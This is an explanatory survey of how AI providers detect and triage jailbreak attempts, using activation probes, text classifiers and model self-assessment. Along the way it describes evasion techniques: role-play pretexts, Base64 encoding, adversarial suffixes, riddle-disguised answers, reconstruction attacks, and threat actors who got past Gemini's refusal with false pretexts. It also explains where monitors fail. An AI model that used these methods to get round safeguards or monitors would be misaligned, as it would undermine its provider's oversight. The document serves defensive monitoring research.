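# Using a language model's internal activations to classify and triage jailbreak attempts

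## What a jailbreak is, what a monitor can read, and what triage must decide

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malware or a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around these safeguards and obtains output they are meant to prevent. Providers watch for jailbreaks with monitors, programs that score exchanges for signs of misuse and flag the ones that score high. Triage is deciding which flagged exchanges to handle first, who should handle them and what to do about them. Some monitors read the text of an exchange, while others read the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. Monitors already use activations to flag exchanges, but it is much less clear whether activations can also help with triage by showing what kind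 of attack a flagged exchange contains.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot with instructions never to reveal how an unreleased novel ends. A reader asks for the ending and the chatbot refuses. The reader then asks for a short scene in which a retired librarian reads the novel's last page aloud to his grandson, and the chatbot writes the scene, including the last page. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call the plain request a seed prompt and the disguised one an attack prompt. They tested 264 seed prompts on eight openly downloadable models, first unchanged and then with eleven known attacks applied, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

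Researchers disagree about when a jailbreak has worked. Some studies count any reply short of an explicit refusal as a success, as Maple and colleagues found, while others require a reply that fulfils the harmful purpose. The difference can be large. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) has separate categories for replies that bypass the safeguards but are unrelated to the attacker's goal, and for replies that provide only fragments of what the attacker wanted. A monitor need not determine whether an attempt worked. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, tests them on attempts, whether or not those attempts would succeed against a particular model. A flag can therefore be correct without showing whether the attacker got anything.

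### Where text and activations become available

When the librarian request arrives, software joins it to the publisher's standing instructions and splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a second step that processes each token on its own. Both steps add their results to a running total called the residual stream, from which most probes take their input. The residual stream has one vector per token at each layer, so a 200-token prompt in a 60-layer model yields 12,000 vectors before the model writes anything.

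A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the prompt is the earliest point at which activations can reflect the entire request. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, running each token through all its layers to pick the next, which produces new activations at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that runs probes inside a live service. An operator can set it to probe the last prompt token, the first token of the answer or every token the model generates.

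A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a vector *h* by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1: *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate probe from the company Reflection AI. It updates a memory at every token but has only about 350,000 trainable parameters. A text monitor is usually a second language model, which may have billions of parameters.

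Khatri argues that a probe can raise a flag before any objectionable words appear and that a text classifier cannot. This is true of a classifier that checks responses, but one that checks prompts has the whole request before the model computes anything. The probe's speed advantage is therefore mostly during the answer, where it can score each token while text monitors process chunks. The operator can make the model wait for the probe's result, which lets the service cut off an answer, or run the probe in parallel, which adds no delay but can't stop the answer. Running it in parallel is often enough for triage, since the label is for a person who may look at it an hour later.

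To read activations, a company must control the machines that run the model, whereas a text monitor works with any model, including one the company rents through an API.

Activations also contain no evidence that was missing from the input, so a probe cannot recover a fact the input never contained, such as who is really typing. Gao (2026) formalizes this argument in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so an ideal reader of the full input could always do at least as well without them. Real monitors are far from ideal, and some receive only part of the input, so a probe can still outperform them in practice.

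### Four labels for one incident

One incident can have four labels. The harm type is the kind of harmful help the user wants, such as malware. The attack family is the group of jailbreaks that share the user's technique, such as role-play or encoding. Severity is how much damage the exchange could do or has done. The actor is the person or group behind the account.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest early account of the split between harm type and attack family. It treats technique and intent as "orthogonal dimensions", meaning that any technique can serve any intent. Its five classes of technique follow the levels of language: spelling and encoding, particular words or strings, sentence structure, meaning, and context (which includes persuasion and role-play). The three intents are leaking information, producing content the system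 should not produce, and making the system perform badly. In the publisher's case, the reader could have used the librarian scene to request the novelist's home address, or could have asked for the ending in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The paper also separates what the attacker intended from what happened, since an attack meant to extract a system's instructions may only stop it from responding.

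The labels for attack family and harm type are defined independently, but they can still be correlated in real traffic. If every encoded prompt in a provider's logs asked for malware, a classifier trained on those logs could appear to detect encoding when it had only learned to recognise malware. The remedy is a matched design like that of Maple and colleagues, who hold the harmful objective fixed and vary the attack. Without such a design, a classifier may score highly on attack families by recognising harm types.

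There is no standard list of families either. Maple and colleagues use four families, divided into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, and *BELLS-O* has three categories. The lists do not nest neatly. For example, *BELLS-O* puts adversarial suffixes, which are near-gibberish strings found by computer search, in the same category as Base64, while Rao and colleagues put the two in different classes. Rao and colleagues also point out that attacks combine techniques, whereas the MLCommons scheme assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism. Some work on "classifying jailbreaks" sorts by type of harm instead. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), for instance, groups prompts by the cyberattack they would support, such as phishing. An accuracy figure for sorting jailbreaks therefore means little unless the reader knows which list the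 classifier used.

Severity depends on what the attacker gained, and the same technique aimed at the same harm can yield nothing or a working program. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity and says the field has no agreed one. Counting an attacker's methods is a poor substitute for such a scale. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and scored each on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27). These were not jailbreak techniques but entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do to computer systems.

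The actor is the label least likely to be identifiable from a single exchange. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system the group had already compromised. Gemini declined. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition, and received useful help. The report notes that the same prompts would be benign from a genuine contestant. An Iranian state-backed group seeking custom malware posed as a student with a final project. These two unrelated groups used the same attack family, a false pretext, for different ends. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more cases of other groups inventing personas.

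An attacker's skill used to be a clue to who they were, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal", because AI now gives lone operators abilities that once required a team. Anthropic's investigators attributed one campaign to a Russian espionage group based on an operator's language, working methods and choice of targets. This kind of evidence accumulates over many sessions.

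### What a flag is worth

A monitor produces a score for each case and flags the case when the score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either. Reviewers care about precision, the share of flags that are right, which depends on both rates and on how rare harmful cases are.

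A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and uses a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand, but its precision is 90 divided by 10,090, or about 0.9%, so more than 99% of its flags are false. Axelsson (1999) described the same problem in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins, because break-ins are so rare among ordinary events. Axelsson (2000) gives a medical example in which one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate. Someone who tests positive then has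 about a 1% chance of being ill.

At the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000 for half the flags to be correct. A rate that low is also hard to verify. Alfano and colleagues ran several monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and one text monitor flagged none of them at either threshold they tried. But the 95% interval for its true false-positive rate extends up to 0.12%, slightly higher than the rate in the example above. Confirming a rate of one in 110,000 would take several hundred thousand harmless cases with no false flags.

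Published scores can overstate a monitor's usefulness in two further ways. First, a false-positive rate can look low when it is counted per check rather than per task. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes about 40% per task if each task gives the monitor ten independent chances to misfire. Second, AUROC, a common summary score, covers every possible threshold, while an operator must choose one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On a test of attacks against tool-using agents, Gao found that a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms. The sample is small, but it shows that a probe can rank cases well overall and still fail to detect attacks at a particular threshold.

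### What a family label would have to add

All 10,090 cases in the reviewer's queue are labeled "harmful", so the label cannot help rank them. Reading one day's cases at two minutes each would take about 336 hours.

An attack-family label would reduce reviewers' work if true and false flags fell into different families. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of the 90 true flags and 200 of the 10,000 false ones as encoded requests. A reviewer who starts with that group would find that 23% of the cases are harmful, compared with 0.9% in the whole queue. If the classifier instead gave that label to two-thirds of the true flags and two-thirds of the false ones, the share of harmful cases would be the same as in the whole queue, however accurate the labels were. The label therefore has to add information that the harm score lacks. It may not do so when both come from the same activations, because whatever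 causes an error in the score may also cause one in the label.

Grouping flags can also help without improving precision. If 2,000 false flags come from one popular role-playing game, a reviewer can sample a few dozen and clear most of the rest together. If 40 true flags share an unusual disguise, they may belong to one campaign, and safeguard engineers can work on that disguise. Both uses require groups that are fairly pure and narrower than "role-play".

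A provider can't judge urgency from a jailbreak's family, though, and the family can be misleading about harm. Three of the larger systems that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak attempts than to plain requests. One possible explanation is that these systems refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. A monitor that reacted to the same resemblance would flag the novelist's fans along with the malware authors. A provider still needs the harm type to send a case to the right specialist, and it needs the severity, and often the account's history, to decide how fast to act.

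### Read activations, read text, or combine them

One reason to monitor activations is that it saves compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes reusing features that the model has already computed instead of running another language model over the full output. Probes can also be more accurate. In long sessions where a model acts as an agent, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

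Some results in the same study favour text monitors. On isolated requests about cyberattacks, all three text monitors beat the probe at low false-positive rates. They also flagged fewer of the harmless coding sessions, although there they scored whole sessions while the probe scored every token. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading text rather than activations, because the probe had been trained on about a million labelled passages, while the text monitors were general-purpose models working from a written policy.

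*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites Anthropic's production safeguards, which combine external classifiers with linear probes. These safeguards also arrange classifiers in cascades, where a monitor that uses little compute passes uncertain cases to one that uses more.

The disagreement is partly about cost and delay, and partly about how well each kind of monitor detects attacks that were absent from its training data or that attackers have revised to evade it. Triage first depends on whether activations distinguish attack families when the harm type is held fixed, and whether they do so better than a language model that reads the prompt. Detection scores cannot be used to determine either. If activations do distinguish attack families better, it also matters whether the pattern holds after the provider replaces the model.

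## The case for reading the model's activations

Advocates of probes want to reuse work the model has already done. To answer a request, the model must build some representation of what the user wants, and a probe, which is a small classifier, can start from that representation instead of the words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while one pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, which could serve as a text monitor, takes about 8 billion.

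That overhead is low enough for a provider to score every token. Advocates also hope that activations will reveal meaning hidden by disguised wording. One example from Cunningham and colleagues is a riddle about how to capture "winter's breath", born of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The clues identify hydrogen and salt, and the answer describes, in the same whimsical language, how to make hydrochloric acid. A monitor that checked only the answer would not flag it. But to answer usefully, the model must have connected the riddle with the acid somewhere in its layers, and a probe might detect that connection.

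Some companies already use activation probes. Google DeepMind runs them in its public Gemini service to detect misuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer.

### Reusing the model's work

Besides using probes, developers can get this saving by having the model assess its own conversations. As a model writes, it stores results from its attention steps so that it need not recompute them for earlier tokens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reuses these stored results. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then writes a short assessment that gives the harm type, a priority score for human review, a one-sentence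 explanation and whether Claude refused. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5's assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

For triage, this method is a serious alternative to a probe. It gives a reviewer the harm type and a written reason, and nobody has to train a separate classifier for each harm type. A probe still takes less compute, and it produces a score at every token rather than only at the end of the response.

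The argument from reuse has a weakness that self-assessment avoids. A model computes whatever helps it produce the next token, which may not include an answer to the monitor's question. To respond to a request in Base64, it has to decode the string, but it does not have to recognize that encoding is a known way around safeguards or identify the attack family. Asking the model about the request makes it work this out. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, combined asking with probing by giving the model a description of the monitoring task before applying a linear probe. They found that the probe then made better use of limited training data. Processing the description requires new computation, however, which offsets part of the computation saved by reuse.

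### Present in the activations, missed by the probe

Activations can contain conclusions that a model leaves out of its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. A description that allows an accurate rebuild must have captured much of what the vector encodes. When the method was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. Other descriptions included traits of the user, such as occupation, that a reader could infer from the context.

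Gao's argument implies that a careful reader of the prompt could also have inferred those traits. Probes can therefore have an advantage over a text monitor only if the monitor checks just the answer or is less capable than the model it watches.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests fairly directly whether reading activations helps catch disguised requests, using requests for help with cyberattacks. When the requests were altered with published tricks, such as appending an adversarial suffix, the paper's preferred probe missed 2.4% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote requests as narratives with the attack woven in, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. The two monitors had different false-positive rates, so the comparison is rough. Still, the probe did worst on the narratives, where a monitor that responded to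 meaning should have had its biggest advantage.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the probe's design. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 70.5% of the prompts altered with published tricks, and it raised more false alarms than the preferred probe on short harmless prompts. Both probes took their input from the same layer, so the activations contained the information that the simpler probe failed to extract.

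A probe can fit its training data without finding anything that the model represents. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built takes vectors of 5,120 numbers. A linear classifier on vectors of that size can reproduce almost any set of labels for up to 5,121 examples, even random ones. A perfect score on 5,000 training prompts would therefore not be evidence that the probe had found anything. The developer has to test it on new examples, preferably with different topics and wording.

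Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, based on what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without fitting labels. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Models evidently represent some harmful content quite explicitly, though labels still improve detection.

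### Building a linear probe

To build a linear probe, a developer collects exchanges labeled "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. The model's weights stay fixed. The exchanges need not come from that model. Alfano and colleagues also took conversations produced by other models and ran them through the one they wanted to monitor.

The probe's raw score for a token is the weighted total *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*. The function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) then converts this score into the probability *p*. A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, +6 gives about 0.998, and −4 gives about 0.018.

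Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the loss −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *y* is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. Each step changes *w* in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*h*, so the weights change more when the predicted probability *p* is further from the correct label. Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers, *h* = (1.5, 0.5), and the probe starts with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. The raw score is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the example is harmful. If the example is harmless, a step of size one changes *w* to (0.68, −1.44) and *b* to −1.38, which lowers the probability to 0.25.

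### Combining token scores into one

The probe gives a score for every token, but a reviewer needs one score for the whole conversation. A developer could use the last token's score or average the scores of all the tokens. Neither method is reliably better. In *attention probes*, a post by the research group EleutherAI, averaging did better than using the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

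Averaging has a particular weakness with long inputs. Consider a prompt of 100,000 tokens, nearly all ordinary code, with a 200-token harmful request in the middle. Suppose that each token of the request has a raw score of +6 and every other token −4. The mean,

*S* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *s*ₜ,

is (200 × 6 − 99,800 × 4)/100,000 = −3.98. The same code without the request would score −4.00, and no practical threshold could separate the two. In a 300-token prompt, the same request would have brought the mean to +2.67.

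Taking the maximum, *S* = maxₜ *s*ₜ, gives +6 however long the prompt is. Unfortunately, a harmless prompt in which one stray token happens to score +6 gets the same result, and a longer prompt has more chances of containing one. The Gemini team's MultiMax probe uses several scoring directions, called heads, and adds up their separate maxima:

*S* = Σₖ maxₜ (*v*ₖ·*y*ₜ).

Here *y*ₜ is the token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it, and *v*ₖ is the scoring direction of head *k*.

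A moving average smooths the scores before taking the maximum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this for probes in 2025. They trained with the plain mean, then in use computed

*E*ₜ = α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*E*ₜ₋₁

and took the highest value. With α = 0.5, the harmful request still reaches almost +6 within a few tokens, while the stray token reaches only +1. That is much lower, but it could still cause a false alarm.

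In attention pooling, the probe learns which tokens should count most:

*S* = Σₜ *a*ₜ(*v*·*y*ₜ), with *a*ₜ = exp(*q*·*y*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ).

The learned vector *q* determines a token's weight, and *v* determines its score. Suppose *q* gives each token of the request 55 times the weight of an ordinary token. In the 300-token prompt, the request gets 99% of the total weight. In the 100,000-token prompt, the many ordinary tokens reduce its share to about 10%, and the final score is −3.0. The Gemini team's preferred probe avoids this dilution by pooling within a sliding window of ten tokens and taking the highest-scoring window.

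The memory in Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe is a running summary *m* of the conversation. Their design, called a minGRU, updates it as follows:

*m*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) ⊙ *m*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ.

The vector *c*ₜ is a candidate for the new summary, computed from the current token. Each number in *z*ₜ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the matching component of the summary to replace. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying component by component. A moving average has the same form with a fixed *z*, but in a minGRU *z* depends on the token. One component could therefore retain a user's early claim to be a security tester while another follows the latest command.

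The Gemini team tested several of these designs on very long prompts, which it made by surrounding short requests with code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes were trained without long prompts, except in the last row.

| Way of combining token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
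| Moving average of linear scores, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention pooling in a sliding window, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that attention pooling can handle long prompts if it is trained on them, but that raised the cost of training 22-fold. The sliding window gave similar results without being trained on long prompts.

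Recurrence was useful in a different setting, Alfano and colleagues' tests on agent sessions. Their recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and wrongly flagged 10.8% of harmless ones, while a probe with attention pooling caught 88.4% and wrongly flagged 16.7%. The differences were much smaller for detecting whether a whole session contained any harm, so the memory helped mainly with finding where the harm was. Alfano and colleagues also list an OpenAI probe, which Makelov and colleagues presented in November 2026 in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. It transforms each activation with a small neural network, applies attention pooling with a decay, and is trained on one label per conversation turn.

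### Training on answers that are still unfinished

A probe that monitors an answer during generation has to score unfinished text, but its training labels describe finished exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same 100 harmless tokens about chemistry before one moves on to nerve agents and the other to cleaning products. The shared opening appears in the training data once labeled harmful and once labeled harmless. The probe minimizes the ordinary loss by giving that opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, so a harmless opening looks suspicious.

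Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by weighting the loss towards high-scoring tokens. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(*s*ₜ/τ), with τ set to 1, so a token at +6 has about 22,000 times the weight of a token at −4. In the harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty if it scores the later passage highly. In the harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token, which is the most likely to cause a false alarm. Weighting by the score's absolute value would not work, because a confidently low score on the opening would again incur a large penalty in the harmful exchange.

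Their other change is to average the raw scores over a window of 16 tokens during training. A live safeguard may block an answer the first time the score crosses the threshold, so one stray token can cut off a harmless reply. A single token at +6 among tokens at −4 raises a 16-token average only to −3.4. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If a passage of tokens at +6 follows a run at −4, the average becomes positive at the passage's seventh token. In deployment they use a moving average instead, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

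They tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Either change alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together reduced it most. Using activations from every layer also worked better than using fewer layers, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding.

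Loss weighting can't fully make up for labels that are too coarse, so a probe that scores every token may still not show a reviewer which passages are harmful. Alfano and colleagues trained matching recurrent probes with the same kind of loss weighting, some on a label for each passage and others on one label for the whole session. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only false-positive rates up to 10%. Probes trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at identifying harmful requests within a session, compared with 0.64 for those trained on session labels. Session labels were slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 0.96 compared with 0.95.

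### From a harm score to an attack family

The Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI probes all produce a single score for harm. To make a probe output an attack family instead, a developer gives each family *k* its own weights and compares the results:

*p*ₖ = exp(*w*ₖ·*h* + *b*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ·*h* + *b*ⱼ).

A probe that sorts activations of 5,120 numbers into the seven families of *Guarding the Guardrails* has 35,847 parameters, which is still tiny. The same method works for harm types, and a single probe can have one set of outputs for families and another for harm types.

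These probabilities must add up to 1, which makes them ambiguous when an attack combines techniques. A role-play prompt containing a Base64 string might get 0.5 for each family, the same as a prompt that the probe could not assign to either one. If each family has its own sigmoid, both can score 0.95. All families can also score low, so an unfamiliar technique can at least be classified as none of the known ones.

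The best way to combine token scores may also differ between jailbreak families. An encoded string is a compact block of text, so a maximum over short windows should detect it. An attack that escalates gradually over ten messages may have no single token that reveals it, so a recurrent probe seems better for that case.

Family labels are in one respect easier to obtain than harm labels, because a developer who creates the attacks knows how each was made. The Gemini team started from a list of functions that each turn a plain request into a jailbreak, and the function's name could serve as the label. Attacks generated in other ways are harder to label. Alfano and colleagues created some of their data with PAIR, which automatically revises a prompt until it works. It might use role-play for one request and a false pretext for the next, so someone would have to examine each result to label it.

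The training set also needs harmless examples of each technique, such as ordinary role-playing games and Base64 strings in normal code. Without them, the family output may mostly duplicate the harm score. A matched design like that of Maple and colleagues, with 200 examples for each combination of seven families and six content categories (five harm types and one harmless), would need 8,400 exchanges.

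A provider that has just discovered a new jailbreak technique won't have 200 examples of it. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from the research group FAR.AI, studies this situation with probes for spam and dishonesty. With only one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives worked better on average than balancing the two classes. Adding positives generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, although adding too many reduced performance. Larger models needed fewer real examples. Spam is very different from jailbreaks, but the results suggest that a provider could try a rough probe for a new family of jailbreaks before collecting many examples.

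### Probes that learn from text models

Many probes are trained to reproduce the judgments of a model that reads text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained theirs on scores from a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. Alfano and colleagues got all their labels from language models, which read each passage with the conversation before it and answered a series of policy questions. They left a passage unlabelled when different possible answers led to different verdicts. The Gemini team relied more on people, with cybersecurity experts labelling its short attack prompts.

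Training a probe on labels from a text model makes it hard to show that the probe detects more than a text monitor can. If the text model labeled an exchange harmless, training penalizes the probe for flagging it. If the test labels come from the same source, flagging such an exchange counts as a false alarm even when the probe is right. And if the text model consistently misses jailbreak attempts that use a certain disguise, its labels train the probe to classify those attempts as harmless.

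The probe can still be right where its labels are wrong. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out over a large training set, so the probe may learn the general pattern without the individual errors. Alfano and colleagues examined passages in harmful sessions that their probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many did appear to be harmful. They point out that the probe could beat text monitors that made a single call for each passage without being better than the labelling procedure, which can use much more computation on each passage. On that interpretation, the probe's advantage is that it can judge every token much as the labelling procedure would, with far less computation.

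Cunningham, Wei and colleagues offer evidence that probes and text classifiers respond to different things. On the attempted jailbreaks, their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three had trained on the same kind of data. Such differences are useful in a combined system, but they don't make the probe better at detecting jailbreaks. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

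A probe can be built without labels from a text model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built one for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a particular trigger appears. As the probe's direction, they used the difference between the activations for a "yes" and a "no" answer to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe was good at detecting prompts that would set off the bad behaviour. The researchers left open whether it would work on a model that had come to behave deceptively without being deliberately trained to.

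For attack families, developers can avoid the problem more practically by applying a known technique to a request, which gives them a label that doesn't come from a text model. They can then score a probe and a text monitor against that label. If the probe detects a disguise that the text monitor misses, the test will count the probe's answer as correct.

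## The case for reading the text

A text monitor evaluates the same text that a human reviewer would read. Its operator can tell it in plain language what to flag and ask it why it flagged something. A linear probe allows neither, because it is only a list of weights.

Text monitors also keep working when the model they guard is replaced. A provider that replaces its chatbot has to run the probes' training data through the new model and fit the probes again, but it can keep the same text monitor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues relied on this when they compared two generations of text monitor, one guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other Claude Opus 4. They argued that the difference between the guarded models barely affected the comparison, because the strength of the whole system depends largely on the strength of the classifier.

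The rules also change. Anthropic's monitoring enforces its *Usage Policy* (2026). The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and the company expects to revise it again as risks evolve. An operator can add a new clause to a language model's instructions the same day, but to enforce that clause with a probe, someone must first find or write examples of what it forbids.

Advocates also expect text monitors to improve whenever language models do. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful general models should notice subtler problems. If so, each new generation of models strengthens the case for using a well-prompted general model instead of a specialised detector.

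### From input classifiers to prompted models

An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer, usually while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built by fine-tuning language models, or training them further on a narrow task. The input classifier receives the whole prompt inside a template that explains the task, and outputs its classification as the next token.

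The output classifier has a harder job, because it must decide at every token whether to stop an answer that is still unfinished. It estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In one version, this estimate is the highest score so far:

*p*ₜ = max σ(*z*ⱼ), taken over all tokens *j* up to *t*,

where *z*ⱼ is the raw score at token *j*. The estimate can only rise as the answer continues. That suits live use, since a service can't take back a decision to cut an answer off. Sharma and colleagues found that this version performed better than one that scored each token separately.

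The raw score comes from a linear layer applied to the classifier's own activations, so this text monitor is much like a linear probe on a second model, which Anthropic trained for detection.

Both classifiers learn from what Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying certain chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests under each heading, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Further steps translate and paraphrase this material, wrap it in known jailbreaks and generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new data.

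Developers must still retrain the classifiers when the policy changes. Only text monitors that read the policy in their prompt can follow a new one without retraining. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the same generated data can train linear probes, which gives probes much of the same flexibility. Fine-tuning does let developers correct specific weaknesses that testers find, and a specialised classifier can use much less computation than a prompted one.

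*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic runs prompted and fine-tuned classifiers side by side, each to detect a particular kind of harm. In such a system, staff can tell the type of harm from which classifier raised the flag.

Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 and the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard, are ready-made classifiers that take a policy and output "safe" or "unsafe". An operator can in principle substitute a different policy, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that guard models are often tied to their own list of categories. The ones it tested had no category for failures caused by prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an AI agent. An operator who changes the policy therefore has to check that the monitor applies the new policy.

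The same paper cites work by Arike and colleagues in which text monitors often did better when they saw less of the record. Arike and colleagues therefore propose extracting the relevant material first and judging only the extract.

### Why the prompt and the response belong together

Further testing of Anthropic's paired classifiers exposed two weaknesses. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a long, innocuous prompt and has the model put them together, so the input classifier receives only harmless pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to phrase its answer so that it looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt, as in the riddle about hydrochloric acid.

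Training cannot fully solve the second problem for a classifier that reads only the output. Suppose a reader persuades the publisher's chatbot to let each rose in a garden stand for a character in the unreleased novel, then asks how the garden is doing. The reply "The white rose dies in the last frost" gives away the ending, though the same sentence would reveal nothing about the novel in answer to a question about pruning. The classifier receives the same input both times and must return the same score, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

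An exchange classifier avoids this by reading the response together with its prompt. It first judges the prompt alone, then judges the exchange again as each batch of new tokens arrives. Reading the response also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer, and the result tends to resemble ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. Cunningham and colleagues gave their input classifier the responses as well, with no special training, and testers then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt.

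A probe on the response tokens already has access to information from the prompt through the model's attention. Comparing such a probe with a text monitor that sees only the output therefore exaggerates the benefit of reading activations. A fairer comparison is with an exchange classifier, which sees both the prompt and the response.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

Anthropic's self-assessment method, in which Claude reports on the conversation after each response, is more useful for triage than a harm score alone. Reviewers can use the harm type to route a case to a specialist and the priority score to order the queue. The refusal field helps them separate failed attempts from possible successes, and they can check the one-sentence explanation against the transcript. The report has no field for the attack family, although the explanation could mention that the request was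 disguised.

Self-assessment falls between the two approaches because it starts from the model's stored processing of the conversation, much as a probe does, but answers in words.

A prompted text monitor can also follow instructions. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports that an administrator can add a note permitting security research on a named open-source system. Claude then allows work on that system but still flags attacks on others.

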